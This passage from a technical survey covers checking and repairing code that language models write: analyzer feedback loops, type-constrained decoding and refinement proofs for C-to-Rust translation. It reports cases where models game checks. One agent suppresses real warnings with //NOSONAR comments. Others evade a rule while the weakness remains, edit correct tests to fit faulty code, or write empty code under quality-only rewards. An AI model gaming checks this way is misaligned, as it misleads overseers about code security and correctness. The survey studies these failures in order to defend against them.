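With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT classified 71.0% of the warnings correctly, compared with 73.0% to 76.5% for the other methods. But that measure gives a hidden bug and an extra false alarm equal weight. In this test, a weaker language model made EVIDENT less useful but not less safe, because a warning stayed in place when its harness failed the checks.

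The variants show that most of the protection came from the full input ranges, which cut the number of dismissed bugs from nine to one. Letting the language model make the final decision using Eva's results was worse than leaving the decision to Eva. The model dismissed four bugs, and in three of those cases it had misapplied C's integer rules.

EVIDENT still left 58 false alarms with GPT-5.5. In 22 of these cases Eva wasn't precise enough, as in the `signed_ten` example, and in 21 the stand-ins for called functions left out something that the real functions guarantee. The language model cost about $0.50 per attempt, and a case took about ten minutes on average, most of it spent running Eva.

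The zero in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. The three checks don't prove that the harness preserves every failing execution. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, although a different language model wrote those harnesses. All but one of the 40 bugs came from a single detector's warnings about sound and I²C drivers. Even if the bugs had been a random sample, missing none of 40 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%.

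## Analyzer warnings and counterexamples as a repair signal

A warning or counterexample can go back to the language model that wrote the code, with a request to fix the problem. The resulting repair loop usually has these steps:

1. The language model writes a program.
2. A script runs the checker and puts its report into a new prompt, together with the code.
3. The language model returns a revised program.
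4. The script runs the checker again, and usually the tests, then keeps or rejects the revision.
5. The loop ends when the checker reports nothing or after a fixed number of rounds.

VeriGen-C repairs ACSL annotations in much the same way. When the feedback comes from bug finders, such repair loops nearly always reduce the number of warnings. They are much less reliable at making programs more secure, because a revision can remove a warning without fixing the defect.

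### What the report contains

The function below is a shortened version of one that GPT-4o wrote in an experiment by Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*:

```python
def get_total_rows(db_path, table_name):
    try:
        cursor = sqlite3.connect(db_path).cursor()
        cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")
        return cursor.fetchone()[0]
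    except sqlite3.Error as e:
        print(f"An error occurred: {e}")
```

A Bandit warning about a possible SQL injection might point to a line that builds a query from `table_name`. The warning identifies the pattern that matched, but not whether an outsider can choose `table_name`. A data-flow path from CodeQL could add that the name comes from a web form and passes through two other functions before reaching the query, which would show the language model where it could add a check.

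A counterexample from a bounded model checker gives concrete values, such as `n` = 4 for the `fill` function, that can be used in a regression test. Running the solver again after a repair exposes one that handles only the reported values. If the language model tried to fix the overflow in `percent` by returning early when `part` is 21,474,837, the solver would find another value, such as 21,474,838.

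There appears to be no experiment that compares all three kinds of report on the same programs. The closest evidence is in *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies. In one study, CodeQL's raw reports helped every language model tested, while explanations written by a stronger model mainly helped models that were good at following instructions. In another, having a language model reword Bandit's reports added only 1% to 2%. Precise locations may matter more than wording. Programs that CodeLlama-70B tried to speed up took 51.9% longer to run when it was given only their total time and memory use, but 9.6% less time when it was given figures for each line.

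### ESBMC-AI

ESBMC-AI was an early counterexample-driven repair loop for C, and Dantas and colleagues describe it as a pioneering use of language models for bug repair. When ESBMC finds a violation, a language model uses the code and the counterexample to write a new version, which ESBMC then checks. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) includes prompts with and without ESBMC's output. The longer prompts direct the model to the stack trace, the type of error and its location.

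Rerunning ESBMC is a good test of whether the violation is gone, but not of whether the function still behaves as intended. For `fill`, ESBMC would accept the correct loop condition, but it would also accept a five-element array, an assumption that `n` is at most 3, or an empty function. To rule out the other three, the repair loop needs tests or functional assertions that the language model can't edit.

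### Experiments with analyzer feedback

Most recent experiments use bug finders on Python. Blyth and colleagues gave GPT-4o 470 tasks and up to ten rounds of feedback from Bandit and Pylint, which checks style and likely errors. In each round, a script marked a few problems directly in the code, usually the most serious ones. It then scored the revision S:

f(S) = −(sum of the weights of all remaining problems) if S passes its tests, and −∞ otherwise

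A serious security warning has a weight of 30 and a style warning a weight of 3. The loop keeps a revision if it scores at least as high as the previous version. If both versions fail the tests, the loop keeps the one whose warnings have the lower total weight. Only 37% of the first drafts passed their tests, so for most programs the tests initially gave no protection against a revision that broke more of the program. About 5% of the revisions introduced new security warnings.

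Lunghi and colleagues' Steering method intervenes earlier, running Semgrep after every line the language model writes. When a warning appears, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue. It does this at most five times per program.

The multi-agent system in *AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) uses one GPT-4o agent to write Python, another to look for vulnerabilities and a third to create inputs for a fuzzer. The agent called a "static analyzer" is a language model, not an analysis program, so its approval guarantees nothing. Bandit, which the researchers used only for evaluation, still flagged 44 of 121 programs, down from 59. Only five programs crashed during fuzzing, and the system repaired all five. The pass rate on a separate set of tasks fell by three percentage points, although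 the abstract says functionality didn't suffer. Feedback from real analyzers improved security more than criticism from other language models in the studies in Kadam's review that compared the two.

Kadam also ran his own experiment with current models. In each round, his loop gives the model up to three findings from Bandit, Pylint and Safety, which checks a program's dependencies. It keeps a revision only if the number of findings falls and the task's example tests still pass.

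| Loop and language model | Most rounds | Programs with security warnings, before and after | Programs that work, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blyth and colleagues, GPT-4o | 10 | 45% → 13% | 37% → 47% |
| Nunez and colleagues, GPT-4o | 4 | 49% → 36% | 91% → 88%, on other tasks |
| Lunghi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, RiskyPy | 5 | 90% → 31% | 96% → 82% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, BaxBench | 5 | 34% → 4% | 66% → 48% |
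| Kadam, Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 43% → 14% | 96% → 90%, on other tasks |

Kadam measured the drop from 96% to 90% on HumanEval+, an old set of tasks that the model may have seen in training. On contest problems published after the model was trained, the loop did not measurably change correctness.

Whether a model can act on a warning depends on the fix required. Replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one is a small change, and this was the only rule where, on more than one model, Steering solved more cases than it broke. Removing `eval`, which runs text as Python code, usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while the older Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

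Some of the improvement comes from trying again. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Having the model criticise its own code, without any analyzer, raised it to 63.5%. Steering's main advantage here was that it used fewer output tokens, 1.7 times as many as a single attempt compared with 18.3 times for self-criticism.

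There is less evidence for C. Kadam's review mentions a loop that combines GCC, CodeQL and KLEE, which searches program paths for failing inputs. The review also covers repairs based on Infer's warnings, but the researchers didn't check whether the repaired programs still worked.

### A clean report from a broken program

GPT-4o's revision of the row-counting function replaced the query with this line:

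```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

Blyth and colleagues present this as a successful fix. Placeholders are the standard defence against SQL injection, but they can stand only for values, so SQLite always rejects a query that uses one for a table name. The function then prints an error instead of returning a count. A correct repair would first compare `table_name` with a list of permitted tables. Bandit would probably still warn about that version, because it builds the query from text. A loop guided by Bandit alone would then select the broken function, but a single test that counts the rows of a real table would expose the problem.

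Lunghi and colleagues measured a similar effect on BaxBench, where Semgrep often warns about a network setting that the task requires. The prompt told the language models to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. This made the programs unreachable, so the share of DeepSeek's applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. The share that both worked and were secure also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such warnings before they reach the model.

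Tests protect against this only if the language model can't change them to suit the code. *LLMLOOP* (2026), a repair system for Java, treats the tests it receives as correct. When a test the model generated fails, however, the model may change either the test or the program. This is reasonable when the test is wrong, but it also lets the model change a correct test to match faulty code.

### Suppression comments

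Most analyzers let programmers switch off a warning with a comment. In SonarQube, the comment is `//NOSONAR`:

```java
public int number; //NOSONAR
```

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) let an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini use these comments for warnings it judged to be false alarms. The agent worked on 1,000 SonarQube warnings in existing Java projects, most of them about maintainability. A change passed if the project compiled, the warning disappeared, no new warnings appeared, and the tests succeeded.

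By this measure, the agent dealt with 96.8% of the warnings. One of the researchers reviewed 291 cases and found that only 86.3% of the fixes were correct. The agent had classified 100 of these warnings as false alarms, but 19 were real. The automatic checks can't catch such mistakes, because a suppression comment removes the warning without changing how the program runs. The checks accepted 303 of the agent's 304 suppressions.

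If suppression isn't allowed, the script can easily prevent it by rejecting any revision that adds a suppression comment, or by running the analyzer with suppressions disabled. If the agent is allowed to suppress false alarms, a person or a separate proof has to confirm that each suppressed warning is false.

### Code that no longer matches the rule

A language model can also rewrite the code so that the rule no longer matches but the weakness remains. Suppose a rule looks for `shell=True` in this line, which compresses a file:

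```python
subprocess.run("gzip " + name, shell=True)
```

The model could replace it with this one:

```python
subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", "gzip " + name])
```

The text `shell=True` is gone, but both lines pass the file name to a shell. If a user supplies the name `a; rm -r data`, both versions run the second command and delete the directory `data`. A safe version would call `gzip` directly and pass `name` as a separate argument:

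```python
subprocess.run(["gzip", "--", name])
```

Rerunning the same rule can't distinguish the safe version from the unsafe replacement, because it matches neither. Ordinary tests may not help, since both versions compress a file called `report.txt` correctly. A security test can distinguish them by supplying a malicious file name and checking whether the second command runs. A data-flow analysis that recognises both ways of starting a shell could also find the weakness. A second bug finder with similar rules would add little. Semgrep and Bandit have overlapping rules for the most common patterns in Lunghi and colleagues' tasks, and their warning rates rose and fell together.

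In 28 of DeepSeek's 354 Steering cases, the warning disappeared and the program worked but was still insecure. This count is an upper limit on how often the model evaded a rule, because a program also counted as insecure if it had an unrelated weakness.

Analyzer-guided methods look much less effective when security is checked independently than when it is measured by the analyzers. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons between a single attempt and an analyzer-guided method. All 12 showed a significant increase in working programs without warnings, but only two showed a significant increase in working programs that the independent check also judged secure.

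A bounded model checker is harder to evade by rewriting code than a tool that matches text patterns, because it checks what the program does. An out-of-bounds write remains a violation whether the code uses an index or a pointer. But if the unwinding assertion is off, a revision could still move the write to a loop iteration beyond the bound, where the checker would miss it.

### Defences that disappear later

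Bug finders can also miss the removal of a useful check, because the remaining code may not match any of their rules. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had language models revise Python and Java programs over ten rounds, with requests such as adding features or improving performance. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted the function `validate_user_input`. The database queries still used placeholders, so Semgrep reported nothing new.

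With GPT-5-Nano, the researchers tried rejecting every revision that added Semgrep warnings. No program ended with more serious warnings than it had at the start. But Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code and found more security weaknesses at the end than at the start in 20.8% of revision sequences, compared with 12.5% when no revisions were rejected.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the Semgrep check made things worse, perhaps because it led the model to make larger changes. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between 20 of 96 sequences with the check and 12 of 96 without it could be chance, and adding the tests to the check brought the share back to 12.5%. The results do show that Semgrep missed many of the weaknesses that the reviewing model reported.

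The paper's own system first lists the program's defences, such as validation functions and permission checks. Besides running Semgrep and the tests, it rejects revisions that remove an important defence without an equivalent replacement. With this system, the share fell to 2.1%.

### Analyzer results as a training reward

Developers can also use analyzer results to train the language model, so that it needs fewer repairs later. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many programs, and training makes it more likely to write programs like those that earned a high reward. A reward based only on avoiding warnings fails, because an empty program has none. According to Kadam's review, researchers on the REAL project found that models rewarded only for quality wrote empty code or comments. REAL therefore combines the analyzer's result with tests, but it evaluates the trained model with the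 same kinds of analysis it used for the reward.

Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward for Python programs that passed their tests and had no analyzer findings, then also evaluated them with independent security tests. The table shows results for the larger model. "Best of four" means that a script sampled four programs and chose one using the example tests and the number of warnings.

| Method, Gemma 4 31B | Programs with security warnings | Working and secure, CWEval | Working and secure, BaxBench |
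|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.8% | 49.5% | 33.0% |
| Best of four | 35.6% | 55.4% | 40.1% |
| Repair loop, up to three rounds | 15.4% | 56.3% | 38.4% |
| Model trained with the reward, best of four | 27.7% | 56.2% | 38.2% |

The warning counts include findings from the tools that guided the loop and the training. CWEval and BaxBench are independent tests that run the programs and check their security directly. Both the loop and the training led to far fewer warnings than best of four, but neither measurably improved the results on CWEval or BaxBench. The same was true for the smaller Gemma model.

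## Type checking and type-constrained generation

A repair loop starts only after the language model has finished a program. Type rules can also guide the model while it writes, by blocking any token (a word or part of a word) that would make a type error unavoidable. This can prevent many compiler errors, but in the largest test so far, models wrote fewer working programs with these constraints than without them.

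### What a type checker proves

A type describes which values an expression can have and which operations apply to them. The checker works out the type of each expression from the types of its parts. In TypeScript, `percent` could look like this:

```ts
function percent(part: number, whole: number): number {
  return part * 100 / whole;
}
```

Multiplying or dividing two numbers gives a number, so a type checker can prove that the result is a number for all permitted inputs, without a harness or solver. The proof also covers loops without unrolling them, because a variable keeps its declared type in every iteration, so the declaration works as a simple loop invariant.

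The property is narrow, though. `percent(1, 0)` returns `Infinity`, which TypeScript counts as a number, and a version that multiplied by 10 instead of 100 would also pass.

| Checker | What it excludes in the code it covers | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript compiler, strict mode | Arguments of the wrong type, members that a type doesn't have, unchecked use of values that may be null | `any`, casts with `as`, comments that switch off errors |
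| Python type checkers such as mypy | Similar mismatches in annotated code | `Any`, `cast`, comments that switch off errors, missing annotations |
| Rust compiler, including the borrow checker | Type mismatches, references to freed values, changes to a value while another reference to it is in use | `unsafe` |

Escapes from the type system, such as type assertions and `any`, can invalidate the proof that a program has no type errors. If a TypeScript program contains `JSON.parse(text) as number`, the compiler treats the result as a number, but nothing checks it at run time. A coding agent can also silence a type error by adding `any`, much as it can silence an analyzer with a suppression comment. Even without escapes, TypeScript misses some errors. By default, it gives `a[10]` the type `number` if `a` is an array of numbers, although the value is `undefined` if the array has only three elements.

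Rust's borrow checker excludes errors that most type systems ignore. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, give an example that works much like this one:

```rust
let header = &text[..8];
text.drain(..8);
let urgent = header.contains("URGENT");
```

Here `header` refers to the first eight bytes of `text`, and `drain` then removes those bytes. The compiler rejects the program because `drain` changes `text` while `header` is still in use. Making `header` a copy of the bytes fixes the error.

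### Type-checking an unfinished program

A language model repeatedly picks the next token from a probability distribution. In type-constrained decoding, the decoder (the program that picks the tokens) checks each choice first. If no well-typed program can begin with the text so far plus the new token, the decoder sets that token's probability to zero and picks again. If L is the set of well-typed programs, the decoder allows only texts from the set

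Lᵖ = {s : some continuation t makes st a program in L}

The language model may stop only when the text is itself a program in L.

An ordinary type checker can't do this job, because it expects a complete program. Suppose the language model has written this much:

```ts
let n: number = "hello"
```

Assigning a five-character string to a number variable `n` is a type error if the statement ends there. But the language model could still add `.length`, which would set `n` to 5. The decoder therefore has to allow the string and block only continuations, such as `;`, that would end the statement too early.

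To check whether a line like this can still be completed, the decoder must search for operations that lead from one type to another. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) treats types as points in a graph and operations as arrows between them. The arrow for `.length` leads directly from `string` to `number`. If the program instead declares a string and the expression begins with the number 1, the path has two steps. Accessing `.toString` leads from `number` to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`.

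The graph is infinite because every number has a method `valueOf` that returns the number, that method has its own `valueOf`, and so on. The search therefore skips function types that are nested more deeply than both the current type and the required one, unless they return a basic type the search hasn't reached yet. The search is then guaranteed to finish, but it can miss an unusual path and block a valid program.

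### The prefix automaton

The search is part of a checker that Mündler and colleagues call a prefix automaton. The automaton reads the program one character at a time and tracks the declared variables, their types and the type required at the current position. In one of their examples, the program so far ends with `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string as its first argument.

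| Next piece of text | What the automaton does |
|---|---|
| `;` | Blocks it, because the call isn't finished |
| `ber` | Blocks it, because the program has no variable called `number` |
| `()` | Blocks it, because `num` isn't a function |
| `, 10)` | Blocks it, because `num` isn't a string |
| `.toString()` | Allows it |

A syntax check alone would block only the semicolon. The language model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)` when it had no type constraints, and the program didn't compile. Type constraints made it generate `.toString()` instead.

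A prefix automaton is an automaton in which every reachable state has some path to a complete, accepted program. If at least one state remains after a token, the text can still be completed; otherwise, the decoder discards the token. Mündler and colleagues prove, for a small core language, that the automaton accepts only well-typed programs. Any program the language model finishes will therefore type-check, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the model will finish one.

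An extension of the automaton covers part of TypeScript. It doesn't support user-defined classes, type declarations, enums, most library imports or calls to functions defined later in the file.

### The 2025 experiments

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight language models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of two sets of short tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, type constraints reduced the number that didn't compile from 292 to 94 of 3,816 on HumanEval, and from 248 to 117 of 2,304 on MBPP. Perfect syntax checking would have prevented only 48 of the 540 failures that occurred without the constraints.

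The gain in programs that passed the tests was much smaller, at 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the language model and the task set. The average relative increase was 3.5% for writing programs from descriptions, 5.0% for translating them from Python and 37.0% for repairing programs that hadn't compiled. The median time per task rose by an average of 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP.

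These figures come from a design that favours the constraints. Because the automaton covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that already compiled and regenerated only the failures with constraints. The constraints therefore could not break a working program. Some failures would probably also have compiled on a second attempt without constraints, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

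Many of the remaining errors were programs that the model never finished writing. In one, the decoder blocked CodeLlama 34B from calling `.sort` on a number, and the model instead wrote `.toString` followed by a long chain of further calls.

### Constraining every program

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same decoder and the same six language models but constrained every program from the start. They ran each combination ten times at three temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses tokens. Including the unconstrained runs, this produced about 104,000 programs. On MBPP, they tested only the weakest and strongest of the six models.

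Generation stopped after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. A program that reached either limit counted as a functional failure, and the compiler checked the unfinished text for the type-safety figures. The table shows results at temperature 1.0, the setting of the 2025 study:

| Language model and tasks | Passes tests: unconstrained → constrained | Compiles: unconstrained → constrained | Constrained programs that reached a limit |
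|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 28.5% → 26.6% | 83.3% → 87.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 43.3% → 38.7% | 78.7% → 83.1% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 59.2% → 53.0% | 94.1% → 93.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, HumanEval | 70.4% → 68.4% | 97.6% → 96.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 81.5% → 74.7% | 97.2% → 94.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 78.5% → 72.2% | 94.9% → 92.3% | 3.1% |
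| DeepSeek Coder 33B, HumanEval | 71.2% → 61.8% | 96.0% → 91.3% | 6.9% |
| CodeLlama 34B, HumanEval | 40.8% → 39.4% | 85.5% → 92.0% | 6.3% |

The constraints made programs from Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama 34B more likely to compile. Programs from the other four models became less likely to compile, partly because unfinished programs rarely do. Functional correctness was lower with constraints in every row of the table, and also at the two lower temperatures. The drop in correctness was not statistically significant for Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama 34B on HumanEval at temperature 1.0.

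Counting timeouts as failures is reasonable because an unfinished program is useless. But timeouts explain only part of the loss. Qwen2.5 32B lost 6.8 percentage points on HumanEval, although only 2.4% of its constrained programs reached a limit. The decoder also crashed on some programs, and others compiled but gave wrong answers.

### When constraints mislead

Biagiola and colleagues trace much of the damage to valid programs that the decoder doesn't allow. One task is to count the even and odd palindromes up to n. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote a solution with a line much like this one:

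```ts
if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) evenCount++;
```

In one case, without constraints, the language model used `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript permits but the decoder doesn't support. With constraints, the decoder allowed `is` but blocked the rest of the name, so the language model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for "not a number". It then wrote a helper called `isN` that nothing calls. The program type-checks but gives wrong answers. In other cases, the language model repeated itself until it reached a limit.

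Such conflicts are common. Of 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints and that compiled, the decoder's type check rejected 982, or 23%. Biagiola and colleagues describe the problem with three sets: M, the programs that the language model is likely to write; T, the valid programs; and C, the programs that the decoder allows. If C contains only valid programs, constraints are safest when

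(M ∩ T) \ C = ∅

The decoder shouldn't block any valid program that the language model is likely to write. If it blocks one, the model has to continue with text that it would otherwise be unlikely to write. At the lowest temperature, constrained programs were significantly less likely under the model's probabilities on 22% of the tasks, and more likely on only 2%. Gemma 2 2B showed no significant difference on tasks that it solved both with and without constraints.

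To test this explanation, the researchers had models generate TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and constrained only its syntax. With the complete grammar, the share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, which already made almost no syntax errors. When the researchers removed the optional space before an equals sign from the grammar, the 80B model's share fell to 1.9%, and most of its runs timed out. Forbidding comments had no such effect, so the effect depends on how often the language model uses the missing feature.

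Training the language model to suit the decoder helped somewhat. On HumanEval at the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0%. The training tasks came from the same sets as the test tasks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

Even a decoder that blocks no valid program can distort the model's choice of program, because it filters one token at a time. Suppose a language model is likely to call `matrix_rank`, which the library doesn't have, and the library's only function beginning with `matrix_` is `matrix_power`. The decoder allows `matrix_`, after which the model can only write `power`. *AdapTrack* (2025) reports a case in which constraints raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.20% to 57.70%.

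The 2025 and 2026 results are consistent. Constraints can fix programs that would otherwise fail to compile, but applying them to every program also breaks some that would have worked. For ordinary TypeScript, it therefore makes sense to let the language model write without constraints, run the real compiler, and use constraints only after a failure, if at all.

### Newer constraint methods

Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ChopChop*, make such decoders easier to build by separating the grammar from the rules about meaning. Their type rules never block a well-typed program within the supported part of TypeScript, though they may be late to detect that a partial program can't be completed. In 1,080 runs with three small language models, 932 programs compiled, compared with 781 without constraints. The 2025 decoder reached 1,035 because it supports more of the language. With only the grammar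 enforced, 651 compiled, fewer than without constraints, because the language models kept trying to use features outside the supported part. Nagy and colleagues didn't test whether the TypeScript programs worked.

A late correction can fail. In one of their examples, a program declares `const divisors` and later tries to reduce its value. The decoder blocks the assignment, but it can't go back far enough to fix the real mistake, which was writing `const` instead of `let`.

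*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) checks for more than type errors. While CodeLlama 13B writes C, a solver checks for null pointer dereferences, division by zero and uninitialised variables. If the program hasn't checked whether `arr` is null, the decoder blocks `arr[`, but the model can still continue `arr` into the missing check, `arr == NULL`. Once the model has written `*arr`, it is usually too late to add the check, because the `*` already commits the program to dereferencing the pointer.

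The solver reached its five-second limit on 22% to 25% of checks, and the decoder provisionally accepted the tokens being checked. A successful check typically took one to two seconds, which is slow for a single token. AGDecode also doesn't model memory, so it can't check whether an array index is in range. Maghera and colleagues give examples of blocked errors but don't report how many finished programs were safe or correct.

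For Rust, *TreeCoder* (2025) uses rust-analyzer, a code-editor tool that reports syntax and type errors. TreeCoder raised the share of programs that compiled from 63.8% to 88.3% on a Rust version of MBPP.

### What stronger language models gain

Constrained decoding needs the language model's token probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest language models usually don't provide. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore use compiler errors. While the language model is writing Rust, their tool repeatedly turns the unfinished program into a complete one and compiles it. In the `header` example, once the language model has written `let urgent = header.`, the tool replaces that line with `&header;`, adds a placeholder for the function's result and closes the function. The Rust compiler then reports the conflict between `header` and `drain`, and the language model starts again with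 the unfinished code and the error message.

The tool ignores errors that later code could still fix, such as a call to a function, like `isPalindrome`, that the program hasn't defined yet. It may also catch an error late, but this does little harm because the compiler checks the finished program. In a separate test on faulty files, the tool reported half of the errors within three lines of where the compiler located them. Waiting for the complete file delayed detection by a median of 89 lines.

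The experiments compared this early feedback with ordinary compiler feedback on finished code. One task was to translate C libraries into Rust, and the other was to use recently changed library functions. The table shows four of the seven language models:

| Language model and task | Doesn't compile: ordinary → early feedback | Passes tests: ordinary → early feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation | 7.5% → 2.6% | 61.0% → 62.3% |
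| Claude Opus 4.8, changed functions | 6.7% → 0.0% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, translation | 3.9% → 1.8% | 61.0% → 61.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, changed functions | 13.3% → 3.3% | 75.0% → 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, translation | 38.6% → 11.0% | 39.9% → 53.9% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, changed functions | 13.3% → 3.3% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, translation | 36.0% → 35.1% | 30.3% → 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, changed functions | 43.3% → 43.3% | 48.3% → 41.7% |

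Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex had few compiler errors left after ordinary feedback, so early feedback could improve their results only a little. Opus's gain on the changed functions appears to be a single extra success in 60 runs. Kimi K2.7 Code gained the most on translation, where more than a third of its programs still didn't compile after ordinary feedback. Qwen3.5 9B had about as many failures but gained little, and it often repeated the same faulty beginning after seeing the error.

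## Proving that a rewritten program matches the original

Many of the proofs so far depended on a statement of what the code should do, and language models often made that statement too weak or copied the code's mistakes into it. When a model translates a program into another language or makes it faster, nobody has to write such a statement, because the original program determines the right result for every input and a checker only has to compare the two versions.

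The original's mistakes become part of the specification too. If a C function rounds prices the wrong way, the comparison will reject a Rust translation that rounds them correctly. Maintainers usually want this during a migration, because other code may depend on the old behaviour and they can fix the mistake separately.

### Equivalence and refinement

Two programs are equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same result for each of them. For C, this definition is too strict, as a function that finds the midpoint of two integers shows:

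```c
int mid(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
```

```rust
fn mid(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { (a + b) / 2 }
```

If `a` and `b` are both 2³⁰, their sum is 2³¹, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. This overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so the C standard allows any outcome. As with `percent`, a Rust debug build panics, while a release build wraps the sum to −2³¹ and returns −2³⁰. An equivalence check therefore has no defined C result to compare with the Rust result.

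Refinement avoids this problem. A new program refines the old one if the old program allows everything that the new one can do:

Beh(new) ⊆ Beh(old)

Beh stands for the set of possible behaviours. When both inputs are 2³⁰, the C function's set contains every behaviour, so both Rust builds pass. When the sum fits in a signed 32-bit integer, the set contains a single result, and the Rust function has to return it. The C function, however, doesn't refine the Rust one, because a C compiler could make `mid` return 7 when both inputs are 2³⁰, and neither Rust build would.

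A translator may therefore repair the overflow, as long as the new program returns the same result as the original wherever the original does not overflow. The formula `a + (b - a) / 2` correctly gives 2³⁰ for the inputs above. But for `a` = 3 and `b` = 0 it returns 2, while the original returns 1, because both languages round division towards zero. Adding the numbers as 64-bit integers, halving the sum and converting the result back to 32 bits does refine the original.

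### Comparing samples, bounded executions and expressions

The simplest way to compare the programs is to run both on the same inputs. The original program supplies the expected results, so a script can generate as many inputs as time allows, but the programs could still differ on inputs it didn't generate.

Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, add a bounded model checker. Their tool, VERT, first compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run, and a rule-based tool converts the WebAssembly to Rust. The result is almost unreadable, but no language model has touched it, so it can serve as a trusted reference. A language model then writes a readable translation, and VERT compares it with the reference in three stages of up to two minutes each:

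- It runs both versions on random inputs.
- Kani searches for a difference within a fixed unwinding bound, with the unwinding assertions off.
- Kani raises the bound until the unwinding assertions hold as well.

If a check fails, the language model gets the counterexample and tries again, up to 20 times in total. Claude 2 produced Rust that compiled for 339 of 520 C programs. Of these, 209 passed the random tests, 193 the bounded check and only 15 the last stage. Most of the programs that Kani couldn't verify have loops over their input, which makes full unrolling impractical. Even the last stage checks arrays only up to the size used in one sample call.

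The counterexamples were valuable as feedback. Without them, repeated attempts got only 29 C programs through the bounded check.

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on named unknowns instead of numbers. A tool called KLEE writes each result of the C and Rust functions as an expression in terms of their inputs. For a function that converts a character code `cp` to lower case, one path through the code gives `cp + 40` in both languages. RustAssure removes differences that come only from the Rust compiler, then compares the structure of the two expressions. It doesn't use a solver to check whether they are equal, so it may report a difference between expressions that are written differently but have the same value.

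This method exposed a bug in a translated function that decodes UTF-8 text. For the invalid bytes C2 41 (in hexadecimal), the C version returns −1 and stores the first byte, C2, in an output variable. The Rust version also returns −1 but stores 02, because the language model left out a line that resets the variable. The library's unit tests checked the −1 but not the stored byte.

Bai and Palit argue that symbolic execution can guarantee correctness because it can explore all paths. In their own runs, however, it reached only 72% to 96% of the instructions in the Rust versions of the five C programs. With GPT-4o, 72% of the output values matched, which is strong evidence for those values but does not prove that they match for every input.

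### How R2C2 proves refinement

A proof for executions of any length needs a different method. R2C2, the tool that Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, describe, has AI agents write refinement proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Their main example, slightly rewritten here, is a function that looks for duplicates in an array:

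```c
bool has_duplicate(const int *a, size_t len) {
    int copy[len];
    memcpy(copy, a, len * sizeof(int));
    sort(copy, copy + len);
    for (size_t i = 1; i < len; i++) {
        if (copy[i - 1] == copy[i]) return true;
    }
    return false;
}
```

```rust
pub fn has_duplicate(a: &[i32]) -> bool {
    let mut copy = a.to_vec();
    copy.sort();
    copy.windows(2).any(|pair| pair[0] == pair[1])
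}
```

The C and Rust versions both copy the array, sort the copy and compare neighbouring elements. Comparing the two programs requires a formal definition of what each one does, but the existing definitions of C and Rust describe behaviour in different terms. R2C2 therefore compiles both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the Clang and Rust compilers share, and uses a single formal definition for both.

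The compiled programs still store their data differently. The C array `copy` is a plain block of integers, while the Rust `Vec` is a record that holds a capacity, an address and a length, with the integers stored elsewhere. R2C2 relates both to the same abstract value, a list such as [3, 1, 3]. For each language, a small driver puts the list into memory in the right form, calls the function and reads the results back as abstract values, which the theorem then compares.

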